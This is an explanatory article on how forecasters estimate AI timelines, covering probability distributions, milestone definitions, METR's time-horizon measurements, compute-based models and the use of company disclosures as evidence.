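# Five kinds of evidence for forecasting AI: academic publications, company releases, sentiment, prediction markets and policy documents

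## What a timeline estimate is and why it draws on several kinds of evidence

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Officials use these estimates to set national policy, investors to allocate capital, and laboratory leaders to plan research. Most attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Forecasters give dates for AGI that range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century and beyond. They draw on five kinds of evidence: research papers, company releases, surveys and other measures of opinion, prediction markets, and government documents.

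### Reading the distribution

A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. It can be written as a function F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. F rises from near zero and may never reach one, since a forecaster can assign some probability to the milestone never arriving. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%, the 25th percentile is the date at which it reaches 25%, and "the probability by 2030" is F(2030).

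In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085 for the full automation of coding. He therefore gave a one-in-ten chance that it would happen within about eighteen months, and the same chance that it would happen after 2085 or never. The median alone doesn't show that the 40% of probability just before it covers five years, while the 40% just after it covers more than fifty.

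Because the distribution has such a long right tail, the single most likely year (the mode) usually falls before the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months after publishing it, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

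The 25th percentile matters to people who have to prepare early. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, put the full automation of AI research at early 2031 for the median and about mid-2028 for the 25th percentile. That is a quarter of the probability by mid-2028 and another quarter in the two and a half years after it. (The commenter then thought about it more carefully, moved somewhat later, and conceded that these views were not very stable.)

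Other forecasters fix the year and give the probability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. A 65% chance puts the median arrival date before the end of 2027, while a 35% chance puts it later but doesn't show how much later. Whether people are asked for a year or a probability makes a large difference in practice, although in theory it should make none. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked half of their respondents for years and half for probabilities. The answers implied a 50% chance of human-level machines within 17 years for the first group and within 34 years for the second.

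Most estimates are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the November 2026 forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments halted AI development in 2027, that alone would not make either forecast wrong.

### Milestones and stages

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. They list eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. They themselves define AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other definitions on the list require that the system pursue goals of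 its own, or that it speed up economic growth tenfold. Another defines AGI by a score on a test, where GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%.

The big surveys use a stricter target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom used the same label for an easier target, machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, so the label alone does not identify the target. Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the median estimates for the two were about 70 years apart.

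People who expect rapid change tend to watch AI research, because AI that improves AI could speed up all later progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call an AI an automated coder if the leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than AI help with coding. An AI is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) if the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Both tests compare AI alone with people alone. An AI could pass either test even if people working with AI did better than both, so an SAR could exist while companies still employed many human researchers. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 definition was stricter and required an SAR to make all human researchers obsolete.

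A milestone also belongs to a stage. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three:

- **Capability exists.** Some system can do the thing, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment.** People use that capability in widespread products and workflows.
- **Societal transformation.** The effects begin to register in productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states.

HLMI and full automation of labour both belong to the capability stage, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The automated coder and the SAR also belong to that stage. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a forecast about deployment, in which the median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030. People with quite different dates for AGI could agree on that forecast.

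The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

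### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to compare many of their past forecasts with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score rewards both calibration and definite forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

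Suppose there are ten events, of which seven happen. A forecaster who gave each of them 70% is perfectly calibrated, and scores

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who says 95% every time scores 0.27, so in this case overconfidence scores worse than having no opinion. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that did not would score 0.01, despite being slightly underconfident, because they could tell the two groups apart.

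AGI is a single event that has not yet resolved, so there are no scores to average. Even once it resolves, one result will be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives 10% to AGI by 2027 and sees the year pass without it gets a squared error of 0.01, as would many people with quite different views. Forecasting platforms have good records on short-term, well-specified questions, but Sarma and colleagues point out that it is unknown whether that skill carries over to a vague target years away. They also cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) know forecasting, but nobody has the data to decide how much weight each group deserves.

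Forecasts of narrower targets have sometimes been very accurate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Russell and Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess had an agreed rating scale for both people and machines, which general intelligence lacks.

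### Five kinds of evidence

The five kinds of evidence differ in who makes them, how fast they arrive and what their makers want. Each entry below is a generalisation with exceptions.

| Evidence | Who produces it | How quickly it appears | Main incentive | Stage it mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic publications | Researchers in universities, institutes and companies | Months; journal versions often take a year or more | Novelty, priority, reputation | Capability |
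| Company releases and disclosures | AI developers | The day of a launch | Sales, investment, rivalry | Capability and early deployment |
| Surveys and sentiment | Survey teams and pollsters | Monthly at best, often yearly or slower | Respondents usually lose nothing by being wrong | Any of the three, depending on the question |
| Prediction markets and platforms | Traders and volunteer forecasters | Minutes to days | Money or standing for accuracy | Mostly capability, as the question's rules define it |
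| Policy documents | Governments and international bodies | Months to years | Law, budgets, politics | Deployment and society |

Publication delays matter more in AI than they would in a slower field. Grace and colleagues ran their survey in autumn 2023, released the preprint in January 2024 and published the journal version in October 2025. Murphy and colleagues partly avoid this delay by surveying a panel of 339 experts every month.

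Papers, releases and policy documents are *raw evidence*, meaning that they contain observations from which the forecaster has to infer a date. The AI Futures Project, for example, made a calculation from the revenue of frontier AI companies, which in late 2025 was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would take six years, until about the end of 2031, to grow 5,000-fold to $100 trillion, which would be most of the world's output. The revenue figure is an observation, but treating 2031 as the date for AGI requires assuming that the growth rate holds and that revenue on this scale would mean AGI. The forecasters find the exercise a little silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but they give it some weight.

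Survey medians and market prices are *aggregate judgements*. Here many people have already made the step from observation to date, and someone has combined their answers. That saves work, but it hides the reasoning, and it invites double counting, which means treating two reports that rest on one underlying fact as independent. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier, with this report as the biggest single reason. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many other people reconsidering their timelines in response to the same report. A reader who counted each of those revisions as fresh news would be counting METR's estimate several times over. (They did not all land in the same place, either: the AI Futures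 Project's forecasters now think an SAR in 2027 likely, and thezvi puts it somewhat under 50%.)

Forecasters can't calculate a base rate for AGI the way an insurer can for house fires, because there are no previous arrivals to count. As Grace and colleagues write, there are therefore no established methods for making these judgements well, and forecasters have to combine "various noisy methods".

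Combining several kinds of evidence helps because each kind misses different things. A careful paper can measure what a public model does but usually doesn't cover what a company is running internally. A launch announcement covers the newest system but reports results on tests the company chose. Surveys can ask about events decades ahead, and about society as well as AI, but the people who answer are seldom trained forecasters. Prediction markets react within hours, but they only cover questions that somebody can settle by a written rule, which tends to mean an easier target than most people have in mind. Policy documents contain little about what AI can do, but a forecaster can check them for signs of a coming pause, a licensing rule or a limit on chips, any of which could shift the date even if benchmark trends stayed the same.

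METR's estimate shows that a forecast can be far off when it lacks one piece of evidence. Lifland and colleagues read the estimate as implying that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November 2026 at under 4%, even though the model already drew on METR's time horizons (the length of task an AI can complete) and several other inputs.

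### Where the list comes from

Technology forecasters have long compared several kinds of source. Watts and Porter proposed five indicators, one for each stage in the life of a technology: scientific articles for basic research, engineering articles for applied research, patents for development, newspapers for application, and the business and popular press for social impact. In *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011) checked this order against yearly publication counts for three technologies. They concluded that activity can follow the order when science drives the technology, but that this is not a general rule. This matters for AI because a company may announce a product before anyone publishes a paper on it.

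Governments and conservation scientists developed a looser version called horizon scanning, which is a systematic search for early signs of change. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe how scanners search papers, news, social media and institutional reports, sometimes with software that classifies the opinions in a text as positive or negative. Britain's Day Review urged government scanners to draw on academia, industry specialists and foreign governments. The method has had some success at picking topics, which is much easier than predicting when they will become important. Researchers who later reviewed 15 conservation issues from a 2009 scan found that five had clearly grown in importance, six had developed moderately, three had not emerged and one had had little effect.

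The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) added two requirements that apply directly to AI. Forecasters should keep updating their forecasts as new signals arrive, because a one-off forecast becomes outdated. They should also draw on both experts and crowds, because experts judge new signals better but can miss developments in neighbouring fields.

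The five-part list is a working convention that doesn't come from a founding paper, and other people divide the material differently. *Advancing Event Forecasting through …* (2025), which is about training AI systems to forecast, sorts its data into prediction markets, public databases, and text collected from the web. Sarma and colleagues divide the field by method. Their expert surveys and crowd forecasts match two of the five kinds here. Their compute-centric models, which estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it, mostly appear in research publications. Trend extrapolation uses data from both papers and company releases. Capital spending, which they treat as an implicit forecast by the firms spending the money, comes from company disclosures. Policy documents match none of their methods, presumably because government documents seldom include a date for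 AGI.

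## Academic publications

Research papers give a forecaster measurements of a trend, models that turn a trend into a date, and early descriptions of new methods that may speed the trend up. The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, has influenced recent timeline estimates more than any other measurement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* calls it flawed but still the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

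### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the AI takes, which is usually several times less.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a financial testing tool to run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. A program scores every task.

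METR measured the length of tasks by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and timing them. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on tasks longer than about a minute, so those lengths come only from the people who finished. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable timings.

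Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the probability of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is 80% when t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

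METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeds at a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest, so the 50% is an average across tasks rather than its chance of success on each one.

### The seven-month doubling and what happened to it

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at a constant rate. They estimated that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. They trust the slope more than any single point, because a batch of tasks that happens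 to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. But o3 lay above the line, and they suggested that growth might have been faster since 2024.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revision, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The doubling times changed as follows.

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old estimates for the oldest models) |
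| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR added new tasks, the long-run doubling time stayed the same and the recent ones fell by about a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster should expect the recent doubling time to move by roughly a fifth whenever METR changes the tasks, even if the pace of AI progress hasn't changed.

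The newest estimates are also the least certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to bracket its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few to establish an upper limit. A month later METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

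Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact. A rough check suggests it is real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised tasks. Reaching Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later takes 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. Even if Opus 4.6 belongs at the bottom of its interval, that is still 2.4 doublings, or one every five months. Sonnet's horizon is uncertain too, so a seven-month doubling time isn't quite excluded. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning puzzles, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months between 2023 and early 2026. The two sets of tasks agree much better on the doubling time than on the horizon itself, which is 38 hours for Opus 4.6 on the puzzles. The human completion times for the puzzles were estimated by a language model, not measured.

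Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing a more flexible relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. They don't dispute the exponential growth. But leading models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes, so some of the very fast growth measured since then may come from crossing this easier range. The growth from Sonnet to Opus 4.6 was entirely above that range.

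METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November 2026 and examined abilities that matter for automating AI research. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

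### From a trend to a date

If the horizon is h now and doubles every D months, it reaches a target H after

D × log₂(H/h) months.

Going from 1-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, a working week, takes log₂ 40 = 5.3 doublings. That is about 37 months if task length doubles every seven months and about 21 months if it doubles every four. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, models would reach 40 hours around March 2028 at the slower rate and around the end of 2026 at the faster one. The faster rate looks closer so far. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reproduces an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, though Todd inferred this from another measure and METR did not time it.

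The same calculation can start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

| From | To | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 hours | 5.3 | 37 months | 21 months |
| 12 hours | 40 hours | 1.7 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 12 hours | 167 hours | 3.8 | 27 months | 15 months |
| 12 hours | 2,000 hours | 7.4 | 52 months | 30 months |

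Kwa and colleagues made a one-month horizon their main target, partly because a new employee starts to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might pick up context as an employee does. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, though the upper end is mid-2031 in their introduction and mid-2030 in their discussion. Using the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, they gave a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2027. These estimates account for noise in the data and choices of method, but not for the chance that the trend changes or that the tasks don't represent real work, which the researchers consider the source of most of their uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend line to a horizon of one working year, states that the resulting dates are an extrapolation, not a forecast of when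 AI will replace products.

The answer can shift by more than the table shows, depending on several assumptions. With a one-month target and a four-month doubling time, the wait is 20 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours and 5 months if it was 66 hours. Requiring 80% success adds 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 10 months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts this delay at about 14 months at the older, slower doubling rate. METR offers little help to someone who needs 99% reliability, because it says it would need many more very short tasks to measure that.

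### Capability indices

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). As Nguyen and Fithian describe it, it uses item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In its simplest form,

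log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ability − difficulty),

where p is the chance of success. The method can compare two AIs that never took the same test, provided that other AIs link their tests together. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one both took a hard one, the old and new models end up on one scale. This matters because a benchmark hard enough for a 2026 model would give every 2020 model a score near zero.

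The drawback is that the index's units have no meaning outside it. A forecaster can extend the line to a score of, say, 180, but then has to decide what an AI with that score could do. One way is to convert the score back into a time horizon. Naam's rule of thumb is that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 15 points would make the horizon eight times as long. Todd's figure of 30 to 40 hours came from such a conversion, using Anthropic's internal version of the index. These conversions are subject to the uncertainty of both scales, and are reliable only if the relation still holds for models beyond the range where it has been checked.

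METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic also relies on the company's version of the index. Changing the index's units wouldn't affect this ratio, just as the ratio of two temperature rises is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Stretching one part of the scale would affect it, and Nguyen and Fithian's easy range between 2 and 30 minutes shows how this can happen.

### Compute-based models

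Before AI agents could do tasks worth timing, forecasters had to work from inputs. Ajeya Cotra's draft report of 2020 is the best-known attempt. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with biology. One comparison was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and a much larger one was the computation performed over the whole of evolution. The model then projected how much developers would be able to afford:

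affordable computation = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms.

The date is the year the affordable amount reaches the required amount. The biological comparisons differ by many factors of ten, so the date depends heavily on the weight given to each. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the required amount moves the date by nine years if the affordable amount grows tenfold every three years, and by three years if it grows tenfold every year.

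Cotra's median estimate was about 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now give central estimates in the 2030s. As the approach predicted, computation has kept growing and more of it has kept producing better AI. The comparisons with the brain are less useful now, because forecasters can directly measure what AI does instead of guessing how much computation it ought to need.

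Cotra now works at METR and uses the time horizon to make short-range forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in mid-January that the longest 50% horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of 2026. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that number literally, because the estimate is noisy, but already considered the January forecast much too conservative.

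### Early signs of new methods

A new training method can change the slope of a trend. Outsiders often first read about such a method in a paper, but the description seldom shows how much it will matter. OpenAI's o1, which Lee describes as the company's first reasoning model, could do tasks of about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, against 4 minutes for GPT-4 in early 2023. Kwa and colleagues listed training AI to act as an agent among the things most likely to speed up the trend, and the later revisions are consistent with that.

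The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success. That works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to show. If a paper demonstrated a reliable way to train AI on such work, forecasters would have a reason to move their dates earlier even before benchmark scores improved, but they would be guessing how far to move them until someone measured the result.

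### What the tests miss

Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to separate them. METR released its revised tasks in January 2026, and its progress report for February already called them nearly saturated (METR, 2026). This is partly because of the mix of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that 66 of the 228 tasks are actions that take a person less than a minute. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those.

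Contamination also makes scores too high. If the questions or answers are in a model's training data, the model can do well by remembering them. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented this across widely used benchmarks. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and Kwa and colleagues also tested AI on a small set of changes to METR's own code that no model could have seen. The AI did about as well as the time horizon predicted when task length was based on how long contractors took, but worse than predicted when it was based on how long the code's maintainers took. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

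That result probably matters more for forecasting than contamination does. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer to the project, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an experienced engineer's work.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions, no colleagues and a program that marks the result. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that for this reason, and because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as changing conditions or limited resources. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones.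 This is limited support for using the graph's slope while being careful about its level, since even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

The objection about timing also applies to the doubling time if the error in the human times varies with the length of the task. If the times were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues found a case of varying error when they repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming problems. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 on their own tasks for models from 2024. They think the annotators who estimated the human times underestimated how long the easy problems take, which made the weaker models look worse than they were. Most of METR's longest tasks now also rely on estimated times, and if those are too long, recent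 growth is overstated.

Naam takes the argument about messy work furthest. Naam calculates from figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths estimated from the capability index are 33 and 41 times longer. If the companies' times are those of people who know the code, the contractors' slowness could account for a factor of 5 to 18, which leaves a gap of perhaps two to eight times. If task length doubles every four months, that gap is a delay of 4 to 12 months. Naam also argues that the gap grew between June and October 2026. This would be more serious than the gap itself, because a forecaster can't correct for a growing gap by subtracting a fixed number of months.

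Two other problems instead make published results too low. First, METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and skips some models. Its graph gained no points between Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and the new version in November. With a doubling every four months, six months is 1.5 doublings, so the May value would have been nearly three times too small by early November. Second, the graph leaves out stronger models that companies have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's study inside Anthropic included three such models, which finished training between July and October.

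### Counting papers

Some forecasters have tried to use the number of papers instead of what is in them, in the tradition of Watts and Porter's indicators. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted S-shaped curves to the running total of well-known AI systems since 1950, and checked the result against AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. Each curve has the form

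L(t) = a / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w)),

where a is the ceiling, w sets how gradual the rise is, and m is the midpoint, when growth is fastest. They added several curves together, one for each wave of AI. The current wave came out with its midpoint around 2024 and a decline around 2035 to 2040 unless somebody makes a fundamental breakthrough. They concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI comprehensively surpasses people and improves itself explosively, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

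Their data stop in 2023, before the midpoint they estimate. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, and METR declines to fit one to its own data for this reason, since small differences early on produce wildly different ceilings. The time horizon has also grown from minutes to many hours since 2024, which is hard to square with a peak in that year. (Jin and colleagues could reply that they count systems, and that there may be fewer notable systems even as each one improves.)

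Since then, the number of new papers has lost most of its value as evidence. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv limited each person to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), described the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, *Times Higher Education* reported the following month. These totals cover every field on arXiv, so they were never a clean measure of AI research. AI now also makes papers in all of those fields easy to write, so a rise may mean more discoveries or just more text. A fall would be no easier to interpret, because it might only mean that the cap had started to work.

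### Which dates this evidence can move

Papers are most relevant to forecasts of when AI will automate coding and AI research, because METR's tasks resemble that work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* illustrates how much they can change a forecast. After the January revision and results for new models, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4.5 and moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

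Those shifts weren't all due to the trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years to one, after being impressed by Opus 4.6. A simple calculation separates the effect of the faster trend from that of the lower requirement. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, it was 11.3 doublings short of three working years. Saving 1.5 months on each doubling brings the date forward by 17 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months more. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated than this, and Kokotajlo's median actually moved by about a year and a half, but most of the change plausibly came from the measured trend. Forecasters have to judge the required horizon themselves, because no benchmark supplies it. Requiring a horizon of 30 years instead of one would add another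 five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate.

The same evidence should change forecasts of broader milestones such as HLMI much less. METR expects AI's time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If AI's horizon in a field is 1,000 times shorter than in software, it is about ten doublings behind. Assuming progress in that field is as fast as in software, the lag is about 40 months if horizons double every four months and nearly six years if they double every seven. METR has found similar exponential growth in the other fields it has examined, but these are mostly fields where someone could build a test.

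## Company releases and disclosures

AI companies know more than anyone about how fast their systems are improving, and they have the most to gain or lose from what others believe about it. Some of their strongest models never appear on public graphs, so a forecaster who ignores company disclosures will be working from old data. But some of these disclosures are partly sales material, so the dates in them may be unreliable. Asking what the company would lose if a disclosure were false helps a forecaster decide how much weight to give it.

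| Type of evidence | Who can check it | What the company would lose if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| A model anyone can test | Customers and independent testers, within days | Sales, quickly |
| A system card (the technical report that a company issues with a model) | Outsiders for the public tests, almost nobody for the internal ones | Reputation, if later tests or staff contradict it |
| Internal productivity figures | Staff and invited auditors | Very little, because the terms have no agreed definition |
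| Spending on data centres | Accountants, lenders and suppliers | The money, if the expected demand never comes |
| A leader's prediction | Everybody, but often years later | Some credibility |

### Models and system cards

A company can choose flattering tests for a launch, but people who use the model can still find out if it is weak. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, looked for an acceleration in four measures of models' abilities. On three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from the WeirdML puzzles, showed no acceleration. Several other curves also fitted each measure well, so the exact rate is uncertain. This is decent evidence that progress sped up when companies introduced reasoning models, but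 much weaker evidence about whether it has sped up again since.

System cards are more informative on that point, but companies mix results that outsiders can reproduce with results they can't. Anthropic's cards include its own estimates of how much progress has accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the estimate was at least 1.5-fold in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in the card for a smaller Haiku model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.) Both estimates rest largely on tests that only Anthropic can run.

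The cards also become less useful as models approach the top scores on the tests. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quoted a thread pointing out that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to the top score on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. At that point, the tests can no longer rule out a large acceleration, and a company must rely more on asking its staff. In the Opus 4.5 card, heavy users of the model reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, which suggests that a few people reported very large gains.

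### Internal productivity figures

Figures on how much AI helps a company's own staff are the most relevant to forecasts of automated AI research, but also the easiest to get wrong by honest mistake. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

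Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original time-horizon study, argued that the figure still implies a lot. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. A simple model of this kind is

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s),

where s is the share of research that consists of coding. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2 if coding is a third of the job and 2.8 if it is half. But if half of the new lines are padding, the true increase in code is fourfold, and the gain with s at one third falls to 1.6. Kwa's conclusion is a personal one, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

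Asking staff how much AI helps them avoids the problem of counting lines of code but has a worse one, because people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial that METR ran in spring 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial is still evidence that such self-reports can be wrong, but it is weak evidence about whether AI tools help in 2026, because the tools have improved enormously since then.

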